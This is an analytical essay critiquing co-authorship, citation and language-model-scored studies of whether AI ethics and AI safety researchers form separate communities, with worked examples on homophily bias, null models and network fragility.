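The analysts most likely classified authors by applying a threshold to each author's score, which is the safety share of the keywords in their papers. They may have counted everyone above 0.5 as safety and everyone below it as ethics, or set stricter limits, such as 0.8 and 0.2, and dropped the people in between. This is an inference from the percentages, since the article does not state a rule. The article links to a repository of code and data that should show which rule they used.

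The choice could change the result a lot. If mixed authors make up 51% of the link ends and pair up at random, about three-quarters of links involve at least one of them. The real share is probably larger, because people with more papers are more likely to be mixed and also have more co-authors.

Roytburg and Miller write that more than four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". That cannot be right if, as the arithmetic requires, some of the authors they counted as safety or ethics are mixed. More accurately, 83.1% of the counted links join two people whose work leans the same way.

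An analyst can avoid the threshold by using Newman's version of the coefficient for quantities such as age. This is the ordinary correlation between the values at the two ends of each link, and for the ages of married couples it is 0.57. An analyst who applied it to each author's safety share, from 0 to 1, would keep every mixed author in the network and treat authors at 0.45 and 0.55 as similar. Feng and Kirkley similarly compared authors' whole mix of disciplines. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix, the median similarity was 0.95 for co-authors and 0.89 for other pairs.

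### Labels and links from the same papers

A more serious problem is that the author labels and the links come from the same papers. When two people write a safety paper together, the paper links them and pushes both their labels towards safety. This guarantees some homophily, even if nobody cares which field a collaborator comes from.

The earlier five-author example shows this on a small scale. When Cleo joined Edie's safety paper, one of the four links crossed between fields, but only if Cleo still counts as an ethics researcher. She now has one paper in each field, so if the analyst drops authors who are evenly split, Cleo and her two links disappear. The two remaining links are both within a field. Homophily rises from 75% to 100% because collaborating across fields left Cleo with an even split, which excluded her from the count.

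The size of the effect is easy to calculate if we assume there are no communities. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and two authors share one paper but wrote their others separately. The analyst labels each author by the field of most of their papers and drops anyone with a tie. An unbiased measure of homophily should give 50%.

If each author has two papers, the shared one and one other, an author whose papers fall in different fields is tied between them and drops out. The remaining authors all have the shared paper's label, so every remaining pair matches and homophily is 100%.

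If each author has three papers, an author's label matches the shared paper's field unless both of that author's other papers are in the opposite field, which happens one time in four. Both labels match the shared paper's field with probability ¾ × ¾ = 9/16, and both are the opposite with probability ¼ × ¼ = 1/16, so the two authors have the same label with probability 10/16, or 62.5%.

| Papers per author, including the shared one | Measured homophily (true value 50%) |
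|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 10 | 55% |

The figure rises again at four papers because ties are possible, and dropping tied authors mostly removes people whose other work differs from the shared paper. The bias shrinks slowly as authors write more papers. Roytburg and Miller excluded authors with a single paper, for whom the bias would be total, but kept those with two, for whom it can be just as large. Two people who wrote several papers together would add to the bias, since all of their joint work counts towards each person's label.

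Tests of statistical significance do not detect this. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with two null models, which are randomised versions of the data that show what a measure would be if group membership did not matter. One shuffles the labels among authors, and the other rewires the links while keeping each author's number of links. Both comparisons give p-values far below 0.01, but both models break the connection between a link and the paper that produced it. In the coin-flip example with three papers each, shuffled labels would give about 50% and the unshuffled data 62.5%. With a few thousand links, that difference would be highly significant even though it is an artefact of the labelling.

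### Repairs

The most direct fix is to label both people in each pair of co-authors using only the papers each wrote without the other. In the coin-flip world, this gives 50% for any number of papers. However, it leaves some people without a label, particularly students who have published only with their supervisor, and the analysis loses the links to them.

A second option is to label authors from earlier work, for example using papers from 2020 to 2022 to set the labels and papers from 2023 onwards to supply the links. Because the labels predate the links, the result shows whether established safety researchers go on to write with established ethics researchers. This works best for pairs writing together for the first time, because an old team may be continuing with an old topic. It excludes newcomers, and there are many of them. Roytburg and Miller's corpus grew from 510 papers in 2020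 to 1,871 in 2024.

Labels can also come from outside the papers' text. Labelling by venue avoids ambiguous keywords, but a joint paper gives both authors the same venue label, so the analyst still has to leave it out. Labelling by employer or department avoids this circularity completely. *Academic Cross-Pollination*, a study of medical research networks, took this approach and found that disciplinary affiliation predicted collaboration on both grants and publications after controlling for demographic, institutional and network factors. Feng and Kirkley object that departments are a poor guide to what people study in an interdisciplinary area, and a computer science department may well employ both safety and ethics researchers. Another drawback of employer labels is that colleagues write together for reasons unrelated to their field. Pepe and Rodriguez's values of around 0.5 for institutions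 show how large that effect can be.

An analyst who wants to keep the original labels can change the null model instead. The analyst shuffles the field scores among the papers while leaving every author list unchanged, then relabels the authors and measures homophily again. In the coin-flip example, homophily would be 62.5% in both the shuffled and the real data, so the false finding would disappear.

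A good null model should also allow for other reasons why people work together. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gender-based homophily in collaborations across a heterogeneous scholarly landscape*, measured gender homophily in 252,413 co-authored papers from the JSTOR archive. Their measure, equivalent to a suitably weighted assortativity coefficient, was 0.11. They then shuffled authors almost entirely within 1,450 narrow specialities, keeping the papers and the number of authors on each. The measure still averaged 0.05, because women and men are unevenly spread across specialities and people mostly write with others in their own. The make-up of the specialities therefore accounted for nearly half of the apparent gender preference. Wang and colleagues also construct an example in which two fields each have slightly negative homophily but show 0.45 when combined.

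The same could happen with the language-processing papers in Roytburg and Miller's corpus, many of which count as ethics. If language researchers mostly write with each other, they will add to the measured separation between ethics and safety even if they have no view on either. Shuffling only within groups of similar venues would remove that effect. Shuffling within narrow topics would remove too much of the separation, since topic is what distinguishes the two fields.

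### How much of the separation survives

The paper network is the best available evidence because it largely avoids the circularity. A paper's label comes from its own abstract, while its links come from its authors' other work. If a coin flip decided each paper's topic, homophily in this network would be close to 50%. The reported 71.2%, with an assortativity of 0.40, shows that people who write one paper in a field tend to stay in it. Prolific authors strongly influence this figure, since someone with 20 papers creates 190 links. Repeated phrases in a team's abstracts might raise it a little, and stray keywords probably lower it.

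Roytburg and Miller attribute the gap between the two networks to a few bridge authors, whose work joins the two literatures while most researchers remain apart. The circularity is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. Suppose two authors have three papers each, one of them shared, and each of their other papers has a 71% chance of being in the same field as the shared one. Labelling by majority then gives homophily of about 85%, close to the published 83.1%, even though neither author pays any attention to the other's separate work. Leaving the shared paper out of the labelling lowers this to about 75%. The paper counts are invented, so 75% is not an estimate for the real network, but the example shows that the published figure could substantially overstate the separation even if much of it is real.

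Even a corrected figure would describe pairs of people and miss individual researchers who work in both fields. In AI and education, Feng and Kirkley found that co-authors tended to have similar backgrounds, but that individual researchers often had experience in several disciplines. Roytburg and Miller's 2,328 mixed authors could be a similar case, if they really work on both subjects. Homophily would then be high partly because these researchers write with others like themselves, and a rule that assigns each of them to one side would count their collaborations as evidence of separation.

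## Testing distance, bridges and fragility against chance

Homophily counts only direct links. Two fields with few joint papers could still be close if many short chains of co-authors connect them, or nearly cut off from each other if every chain passes through the same few people. Roytburg and Miller argue that safety and ethics are nearly cut off, reporting that researchers in the two fields are farther apart than expected by chance, that a small elite carries most of the connections, and that those connections are extremely fragile. Their tables support a weak version of the distance claim. The concentration they found is mostly normal for co-authorship networks, and their fragility figures do not measure how easily the connections would break.

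### Paths and bridges in a small network

The five invented authors can illustrate the measures. If Cleo is the second author of Edie's safety paper, the network is a chain from Ana to Ben to Cleo to Edie to Dev. Suppose Cleo keeps her ethics label, so the first three authors count as ethics researchers and the last two as safety researchers.

The distance between two authors is the number of links, or hops, on the shortest path between them. Reachability is the share of pairs within a given number of hops. Six pairs in the chain cross between the fields. Three of them (Cleo–Edie, Ben–Edie and Cleo–Dev) are at most two hops apart, so cross-field reachability at two hops is 50%.

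A bridge author lies on many of the shortest paths between the groups. Cleo is an intermediate author on four of the six cross-field paths, or 67%. Roytburg and Miller measure bridge concentration, the share of cross-field shortest paths that pass through a chosen set of leading authors, such as the 1% with the most co-authors. A related measure, betweenness, counts the shortest paths through a person between any two others, whatever their fields.

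An author with only one paper cannot be a bridge, because all of that author's contacts wrote the same paper and are already linked to each other. Dropping single-paper authors, as Roytburg and Miller did, therefore does not change the distances between the remaining authors.

### Two ways to randomise a network

Roytburg and Miller's first null model shuffles the field labels. In the chain, there are ten ways to give three people an ethics label and two a safety label. Averaged over all ten, cross-field reachability at two hops is 70%, because seven of the ten possible pairs are that close. The real figure is lower, at 50%, as one would expect if the fields were separate. The person in the middle of the chain carries 40% of cross-field paths on average under shuffled labels, so much of Cleo's 67% comes from her position.

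The p-value is the share of random arrangements that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. Homophily in the chain is 75%, and two of the ten arrangements match it, so p is 0.2 and the result could easily be due to chance. Larger networks have too many arrangements to list, so analysts sample them. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) used 1,000 shuffles to test for racial and gender homophily among computer scientists, and Roytburg and Miller also used 1,000.

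Their second null model, degree-preserving rewiring, swaps links between authors. For example, an analyst could replace the links Ana–Ben and Edie–Dev with Ana–Edie and Ben–Dev. Each author still has the same number of links, but three of the four links now cross between the fields. Many such swaps produce a random network with the same mix of well-connected and poorly connected authors.

Rewiring also breaks up the links among each paper's authors. In *Collaboration in computer science*, Franceschet (2010) mapped 688,642 authors and found that two people with a common co-author had written together 24% of the time. In a random network with the same number of links per author, the figure would be 0.014%. A real network can therefore differ greatly from its rewired version just because people write papers in groups.

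*Configuration Models of Random Hypergraphs* (Chodrow, 2019) offers a null model that avoids this. It keeps the number of papers each author wrote and the number of authors on each paper, then randomises who wrote what. Chodrow shows that using this model instead of ordinary rewiring can reverse the direction of a finding. However, the model would not reproduce all the clustering in a real network. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman attributes only about half of the clustering in several sciences to papers with three or more authors.

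### How far apart the fields are

Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five hops of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. Their preprint also gives reachability within each field.

| Hops | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Average within a field | Safety–ethics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.4 points (p < 0.05) |
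| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 19.3% | 16.9% | 2.4 points (p < 0.01) |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 34.8% | 33.8% | 1.0 point (not significant) |

At five hops, the within-field figure is higher than the cross-field figure only for safety. If the fields were two tight communities, it would be higher for both. Two ethics authors are less likely to be within five hops of each other than an ethics author and a safety author are, and the same is true at seven hops. Safety authors are well connected in general, while ethics authors are poorly connected, even to each other.

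The gap also shrinks with distance. Few researchers write directly with people in the other field, but cross-field reachability rises from 44% below the within-field average at three hops to 12% below at five and 3% below at seven.

The comparison with 21.5% probably overstates the gap. When labels are shuffled among a set of authors, the average cross-field figure equals the reachability of all pairs in that set, as with the 70% in the chain. For safety and ethics authors, that figure must be a weighted average of 23.6% for safety pairs, 15.0% for ethics pairs and 16.9% for cross-field pairs. It can reach 21.5% only if about 83% of the authors work on safety. With Roytburg and Miller's 1,233 pure safety and 1,003 pure ethics authors, it would be 18.6%.

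The most likely explanation is that they shuffled labels across the whole network, including the 2,328 mixed authors. Mixed authors tend to have more co-authors, so giving some of them a random safety or ethics label would raise reachability. The 4.6-point shortfall would then partly reflect how much better connected mixed authors are than pure authors. Shuffling labels only among pure authors would leave a shortfall of about 1.7 points.

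Roytburg and Miller also measure a weighted distance, intended to count people as closer if they have written many papers together. They concede that average path lengths are "superficially similar" within and between fields, but find that cross-field paths tend to be longer. For example, 80% of safety pairs are within a weighted distance of 6.0, but 80% of cross-field pairs are only covered at a longer distance. These percentages must exclude pairs with no path between them, since only 40% of all safety pairs are within seven hops.

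All these distances leave out collaboration on other subjects, because the network covers only safety and ethics papers. Two people who wrote a paper on image recognition together have no link unless they also share a safety or ethics paper. But papers on other subjects can connect researchers in the same field. Newman found that the shortest path between Duncan Watts and László Barabási, who both study social networks, ran partly through a paper on spin glasses, a topic in magnetism. Recalculating the distances with all 102,329 papers that Roytburg and Miller collected would show whether safety and ethics researchers are still far apart when their other work is counted.

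### How much depends on a few people

Roytburg and Miller find that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, and the best-connected 5% on 88.1%. They conclude that communication between the fields follows a "hub-and-spoke" model. The table shows these shares before and after Roytburg and Miller removed the authors with the most co-authors.

| Authors removed | Top 1%: real | Top 1%: shuffled | Top 1%: rewired | Top 5%: real | Top 5%: shuffled | Top 5%: rewired |
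|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With random labels, the top 1% would carry 52.9% of the paths and the top 5% would carry 86.4%. The real labels add 5.1 and 1.7 percentage points. Both differences are statistically significant but small, so most of the concentration would appear between any two randomly chosen groups of people in this network. If the null model included mixed authors, the differences may be overstated, because better-connected people need fewer intermediaries.

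Franceschet's figures show how easily it can arise. In computer science as a whole, the best-connected 1% of authors account for 13% of collaborations and the best-connected 5% for 33%. Franceschet found an average distance of about six hops, and a path of that length has five people between its ends. If each of the five had a 13% chance of being a top-1% author, the path would include at least one such author 50% of the time (1 − 0.87⁵). For the top 5%, with a 33% chance each, it would be 86% (1 − 0.67⁵). The people on a real path aren't independent draws, but these results are very close to the shuffled figures.

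Concentration is also normal for individual scientists. Newman found that, on average, 64% of the shortest paths from a physicist to everyone else in the network went through a single collaborator and another 17% through a second, a pattern he calls funneling.

Concentration is lower in the rewired network, at 38.3% and 77.0%, so the large number of links held by some authors does not explain all of the observed concentration. The rest could come from teamwork and clustering rather than a divide between ethics and safety.

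According to the study's abstract, 5% of *papers* account for more than 85% of bridging connections. But the table counts authors, and the top 5% of authors account for 88.1%. The mistake also appears in Roytburg and Miller's published version. It matters because dependence on a few influential papers would call for different remedies than dependence on a few well-connected people.

In *Feature analysis of multidisciplinary scientific collaboration patterns based on PNAS*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2017) examined 52,803 papers in biology, physics and the social sciences and found that a considerable fraction of authors did interdisciplinary research, including many with few papers or collaborators. The same could be true of safety and ethics, even though prolific authors lie on most of the shortest paths. A less connected person who works in both fields will seldom be on the shortest path between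 two other researchers.

### What happens when the best-connected authors are removed

The claim of "extreme fragility" rests mainly on the zeros in the table. Roytburg and Miller write that after 100 removals the paths controlled by the top 1% "vanish entirely", and that connectivity falls much faster than in the null models. The blogger bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, took this to mean that removing the top 1% of bridge authors reduces connectivity between the two communities to zero.

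The same row of the table rules that out, because 81.8% of cross-field paths still pass through the top 5%. There must be paths left for them to carry. The zero almost certainly appears because the analysts chose the top 1% before the removals and did not replace its members. One percent of 4,564 authors is about 46 people. Once the analysts have removed all 46, no path can pass through them, and the share is 0.0% in both null models too. (If the analysts had ranked the group purely by number of co-authors, the share should already be zero after 50 removals. The reported 13.2% suggests that they used a slightly different ranking for the group.)

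The share for the top 5% does not support the claim either. Over 200 removals it falls least in the real network, by 37 points, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. This is weak evidence of resilience, though, because the share mostly reflects how much of the top 5% is left, and 200 removals reduce that group from about 228 people to a few dozen.

A test of fragility would remove people and count the pairs that still have a path between them. Many shortest paths can run through one person even when a route only one hop longer avoids that person. In Franceschet's network of computer scientists, removing the best-connected 1%, more than 7,000 people with at least 54 co-authors each, shrank the largest connected group only from 85% of authors to 81%. The network broke up only when about 15% of authors were removed this way. When Franceschet removed 15% at random,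 the largest group still held 80% of authors.

Other networks break more easily, with thresholds of 9% for computer science conference papers alone and 7% for journal papers. *Attack Vulnerability of Complex Networks in Center-Based Strategies* (2017) found that a collaboration network of network scientists was not robust either. Roytburg and Miller removed at most 400 people, or 8.8% of the authors in their network, so a collapse at that point would be fairly ordinary for conference research.

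The order of removal also matters. In *Attack vulnerability of complex networks*, removing people in order of betweenness damaged a scientific collaboration network more than removing them in order of their number of co-authors. A thorough test would use both orders, recalculate the ranking after each removal, and include random removals. It would then compare the loss of cross-field connections with the loss of connections inside each field.

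The removals clearly raised homophily, from 83.1% to 85.8% after 100 removals, 89.7% after 200 and 90.7% after 400. The reported figures imply that the assortativity coefficient rose from 0.66 to 0.81. Random removals would on average leave homophily about the same, so the best-connected authors must have had more than their share of the cross-field links. In the paper network, removing the 400 best-connected papers raised homophily only from 71.2% to 74.7%.

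Some of the rise in homophily in the author network may be an artefact, because removing prolific authors leaves mostly people with two or three papers, and the circular labelling described earlier inflates homophily most for them. Repeating the removals with corrected labels would show how much of the increase is real.

### The map of safety research

Over 95% of authors on the Columbia students' map of safety research, presented in *What holds AI safety together*, belong to a single connected component, so a chain of co-authors links any two of them. The students believe that people with several affiliations, often researchers who moved between universities and industry in mid-career, hold the network together. They describe safety as a "trading zone" where different kinds of institution exchange knowledge, money and computing power.

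The evidence for this role is weaker than it looks. The students report that fewer than 10% of authors have multiple affiliations, but that these authors make up over 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. If a quarter of all authors were above that percentile, those with multiple affiliations would make up over 15% of all authors, which contradicts the first figure. Both figures can be right if more than three-quarters of authors have a betweenness of zero, because "above the 75th percentile" would then mean having any betweenness at all.

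This would make much of the result automatic. Authors need at least two papers in the corpus to have any betweenness or to show different affiliations across papers. The students found the same pattern at every threshold they tried, but people with more papers have more chances both to have high betweenness and to show multiple affiliations. Comparing authors who have multiple affiliations with single-affiliation authors who have equally many papers would show whether changing jobs makes a difference.

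The students' weighting also gives large teams more influence than they intended. They credit Newman's weights, but where Newman divides each link by the number of other authors on the paper, they divide by the square root of that number. A 20-author paper then counts for about as much as 21 three-author papers, compared with about seven under Newman's weights.

In a second network, of institutions, the students found an assortativity of 0.087, which is close to random mixing. They seem to have grouped institutions by type, such as university, company or non-profit. Links in this network join different institutions, so papers that Anthropic's staff wrote only with each other don't appear. The low figure is therefore compatible with the students' other finding that the big laboratories are insular. It isn't comparable with the values of around 0.5 that Pepe and Rodriguez found for individual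 authors by institution, because those included links between colleagues.

### How other fields compare

The size of the largest component is easier to compare, because many studies report it. The figures in the table come from Franceschet's survey of earlier work, from Pepe and Rodriguez, and from the Columbia map.

| Field | Authors in the largest component | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety (Columbia map) | over 95% | not given |
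| Sensor-network research centre | 96% | 2.9 hops |
| Biomedicine | 92% | 4.9 hops |
| Computer science | 85% | 6.4 hops |
| Physics | 84% | 6.2 hops |
| Mathematics | 82% | 7.6 hops |
| Social science | 53% | 9.8 hops |

Safety looks unusually cohesive, but the students searched for work by prominent researchers, which would tend to collect papers that share authors. Some specialities are far more fragmented. *Fragments of peer review* found 1,912 separate clusters of co-authors in research on peer review, with an average of 4.1 people each. The low figure for social science may help explain why ethics authors are hard to reach from one another through co-authorship, since many of them come from those disciplines.

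Pepe and Rodriguez's centre also shows that a few links between groups can keep people close to each other, even when they strongly prefer their own group. In 2007, its assortativity by department was 0.47, yet 280 of its 291 authors were in one component and the average distance was under three hops.

No published study applies Roytburg and Miller's measures to another pair of subfields, so nobody knows whether 16.9% reachability or 83.1% homophily is unusual. Research on co-authorship suggests that subject is often not the main factor dividing researchers into groups. *Communities and Patterns of Scientific collaboration* (2010) identified 24 communities from co-authorship links alone. Only five were significantly more uniform in research speciality than a null model predicted, while all 24 were more uniform in institution.

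*Structure of the Scientific Community Modelling the Evolution of Resistance* applied a similar approach to research on drug and pesticide resistance. Its network of 87 authors had 28 components, the largest with 25 people. The paper then tested whether the divisions matched the type of drug or pesticide, the target organism, the modelling method, or the first author's location or discipline.

This method starts from the links, so it does not assume that there are two groups. An analyst could apply it to Roytburg and Miller's network and test whether the resulting communities match ethics and safety better than they match employers, countries or types of conference.

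The same data could also provide the missing baseline, because the papers that Roytburg and Miller started from cover most of machine learning. An analyst could run the same code on other pairs of fields, such as computer vision and language processing, or privacy and fairness. A comparison within ethics would be especially useful, between authors who publish at FAccT and those who study bias at language-processing conferences. If those two groups are as far from each other as either is from safety authors, the network contains at least three communities, and the split within ethics would explain the low reachability between ethics authors.

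## Measuring who cites and discusses whom

Researchers who never write together may still read each other's work, and reference lists are the best record of whether they do. The cross-citation rate is the share of one field's citations that go to the other field's papers. Like homophily, it is hard to interpret without an estimate of what it would be if authors ignored the boundary between the fields.

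### Correcting for size and age

In this hypothetical example, an analyst collects all the ethics and safety papers published before 2026: 800 older ones (600 ethics, 200 safety) and 2,000 recent ones (400 ethics, 1,600 safety). Safety papers from 2026 cite the collection 10,000 times, and 510 of those citations (5.1%) are to ethics papers. Ethics papers from 2026 cite it 5,000 times, and 525 of those citations (10.5%) are to safety papers. Ethics researchers appear to be about twice as open to the other field.

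They also have more of the other field to choose from, because 64% of the collection is safety research. A fair comparison divides each rate by the rate that chance would produce. Age matters too. Suppose 90% of all references in safety papers go to recent work, whatever the subject, compared with 50% in ethics papers. Safety authors would then cite fewer ethics papers even if they ignored the boundary, because most of the ethics papers are older. The expected number of cross-citations is:

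E = N × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)

N is the number of citations from one field's new papers to the collection. For each period, w is the share of those papers' references that go to work from that period, and s is the other field's share of the collection's papers from that period. E is 10,000 × (0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 2,550 for safety papers and 5,000 × (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 2,625 for ethics papers.

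| Invented example | Safety papers citing ethics | Ethics papers citing safety |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-citation rate | 5.1% | 10.5% |
| Rate expected from size alone | 35.7% | 64.3% |
| Observed ÷ expected, size alone | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Rate expected from size and age | 25.5% | 52.5% |
| Observed ÷ expected, size and age | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Each field cites the other a fifth as often as chance would predict, and the apparent difference in openness disappears.

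The analyst should calculate the age shares from complete reference lists. If they came only from citations to the collection, safety authors who avoid ethics papers would also seem to avoid older work, and the expected number would be too low. The analyst should also remove self-citations, which mostly stay within a field and would partly reproduce the co-authorship pattern.

A ratio below 1 is normal even between closely related subfields. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports a similar ratio for five subfields of AI between 2000 and 2024. Only citations from computer vision to machine learning clearly exceeded the random baseline, with a ratio of 1.1. The ratios for citations from machine learning to the other subfields were no higher than 0.3. A ratio of 0.2 between ethics and safety would be low but not remarkable.

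Uncorrected citation rates are a poor guide to which fields are connected. In *Fragmentation of AI research*, Draux mapped citations among 172 research fields and linked two fields only if one received more than 10% of the other's citations. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) found that 7.6% of citations from language-processing papers go to linguistics. Draux's cut-off would leave those two fields unconnected, although the share of citations going to linguistics is 6.3 percentage points higher in language processing than in the average field.

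Reference lists can also connect papers that don't cite each other. Bibliographic coupling links two papers that have a reference in common, and co-citation links two papers that a later paper cites together. In the earlier five-author example, Ben and Cleo's paper on refused bank applicants and Dev and Edie's paper on flattering chatbots both cite Ana and Ben's hiring study, so they are coupled. If a later survey cited both the hiring study and the chatbot paper, they would be co-cited. Coupling is fixed once both papers are published, while co-citations can accumulate as later authors cite the papers together. Neither link shows that researchers in one field read the other's work, since two papers may share only a reference to a popular language model.

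### Roytburg and Miller's reasons for avoiding citations

Roytburg and Miller avoided citations because of the noise and ambiguity already mentioned, and because citations are one-directional. These are good reasons to measure co-authorship first, but not to leave citations out.

Random errors matter little across thousands of papers. If a database lost a fifth of all references at random, the counts would shrink but the cross-citation rate would stay about the same. Wahle and colleagues accept that some citations matter far more than others, but argue that large numbers of citations still support meaningful conclusions. Systematic gaps are more serious. If a database omits the forum posts that safety papers cite, it misses citations within safety and overstates the share of safety's citations that go to ethics.

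A citation may be hostile or perfunctory, so an analyst can read the sentences around a sample of cross-citations and record whether the citing paper uses, disputes or merely mentions the cited work.

Unlike co-authorship links, citations have a direction, so they can show whether one field cites the other more than it is cited in return. They also avoid the circularity described earlier if the labels come from abstracts or venues, because an ethics paper then keeps its label when it cites a safety paper.

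### The missing count

No published study counts the citations between AI ethics papers and AI safety papers. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because a central part of the separation claim is that each field mostly cites its own literature.

Several studies come close to measuring citations between AI ethics and AI safety research. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* groups papers by their citation links but covers only robustness, interpretability and reward learning, not ethics. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts citations within research on AI bias but does not cover safety research. Cunningham and Greene (2025), in *Knowledge transfer, knowledge gaps, and knowledge silos in citation networks*, mapped 306,668 citations among 20,604 papers related to explainable AI. Their map includes fairness and adversarial machine learning (attacks on AI systems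 and defences against them). They report how often papers in each area cite older foundations and recent central topics, but not how often fairness and adversarial machine learning papers cite each other.

Incomplete databases have been one obstacle. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) set out to trace every paper that cites or is cited by a FAccT conference paper. One of the two databases it used had incomplete reference lists. The other resolved references better, but its last release was in 2020, so the citation analysis could cover only the conference's first three years. Some papers also lacked a venue label, so the analysts had to search for them by title and author.

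A first count of who cites whom would now be fairly easy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have already retrieved the full text of nearly all their 3,555 papers, and an analyst could match the reference lists against the titles in the set. Since they gathered many of the safety papers laboratory by laboratory, the analyst should separately report citations between papers from the same laboratory.

### Scores for engagement and integration

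The nearest substitute is an analysis in the revised version of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's paper. They gave the full texts of 3,536 papers to a language model, GPT-6 Luna, and asked it to score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. (The other 19 papers had no full text online.)

Engagement is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. A paper scores 1 if it never addresses the other field, 2 if it names or cites the field in passing, 3 if it engages with its positions, and 4 if those positions or the relationship between the fields are its central topic. Integration is how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns together. A paper scores 1 if it stays within its own field's framing or treats the other field only as an opponent, 2 if topics or techniques from both fields appear only in passing or as tools, 3 if it argues that the concerns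 are connected, and 4 if it builds a joint framework or proposal.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat scores of 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high, which gives four "modes of engagement".

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 |
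| Critical bridging | high | high | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 |

The model also classified 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers as making no reference to the other field. These are shares of papers, not cross-citation rates. For example, if every safety paper had 50 references, and 40% of the papers cited ethics work once while the rest never did, the cross-citation rate would be 0.8%.

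The 15-point difference is also not corrected for size or age. The ethics papers go back to 2018, before safety research grew so quickly, so the early ones had much less of it to cite. The difference may therefore partly reflect when the papers came out.

The clearest difference between the two fields is in the confrontation category, which contains 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers. The difference would stop being statistically significant only if about ten of those ethics papers moved to another category. This gives some support to Häggström's impression that ethics researchers do most of the attacking, although the 26 papers are 1.5% of all the ethics papers.

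The difference in bridging is much less secure. Only 21 ethics papers and 38 safety papers were scored as bridging, and rescoring about three of the safety papers would make the difference non-significant. The difference also nearly disappears among papers that refer to the other field, of which 4.8% in ethics and 5.4% in safety are bridging. Safety's lead therefore comes mainly from safety papers mentioning ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety.

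### Where the labels and scores part ways

The names of the modes imply more than the scores can support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe radical confrontation as an effort to discredit or delegitimize the other side. But the category includes any paper that discusses the other field's positions without combining the two fields' concerns, even one that disagrees politely and with good evidence. One of their examples is the argument that worries about loss of control assume deployed AI systems work better than they often do. That is a substantive objection, and safety researchers could answer it.

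Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe compartmentalized coexistence as pursuing separate agendas and acknowledging the other field only rhetorically. This description understates the connection, because a paper needs an integration score of at least 3 to qualify, which means it argues explicitly that the two fields' concerns are connected. For example, a paper showing that the same flaw makes a chatbot both unfair and easy to manipulate would count as coexistence if it never discussed ethics or safety as fields. Together, the coexistence and bridging categories contain 131 papers (3.7%) that connect the two fields' concerns, 86 from safety and 45 from ethics.

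Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a second model code how the 163 papers outside the disengagement category treat particular risks and remedies. Of its 1,254 judgements, 71% were endorsements, 26% were qualified acceptances, and only 17 (1.4%) recorded a paper contesting a risk or remedy. Nobody checked these codes independently, but they show little outright rejection.

"Disengagement" is the most misleading category name. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage with the substance of the tensions, but the scores show only that a paper does not engage with it, not whether this was deliberate. The category even includes papers that cite the other field in passing, which make up 21% of all ethics papers and 34% of all safety papers.

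Many of the disengaged papers had no obvious reason to discuss the other field. A fifth of them, for example, concern robustness and resistance to attack. An engineer who shows that a classifier still works when some of its training data are wrong has little reason to discuss accountability. Most papers in any field do not discuss another field's positions, and without scores for a comparable pair, such as computer vision and language processing, nobody can tell whether 95.4% is high.

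### How reliable the scores are

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves. Cohen's kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their score if they found them justified. This raised kappa to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

The higher figures partly measure how persuasive the model's explanations were. A reader who has just seen a fluent argument for a 3 is more likely to accept a 3, even if an equally good case could be made for a 2. The original figures are the better estimate of independent agreement, and they are modest for scores that determine a paper's category. Agreement on the four categories would be more informative, because a disagreement between 2 and 3 changes a paper's category but one between 1 and 2 does not.

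The sample also measures false alarms better than missed papers. It included all 172 papers that the model had first placed outside disengagement, but only 100 of the 3,364 others. Even if the model classified all 100 correctly, its true error rate on the 3,364 could plausibly be as high as 3%. That would mean about 100 missed papers, compared with the 163 in the final count. A stronger check would have two people score a few hundred randomly chosen papers without seeing the model's output.

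### What a missing citation means

Authors may leave a paper uncited because they have never heard of it, reject it, consider it irrelevant or wrote before it existed. They may also have learned its ideas from a textbook or a colleague. Only some of these reasons involve separation between communities, so an analyst has to ask how many citations to expect given the subject matter.

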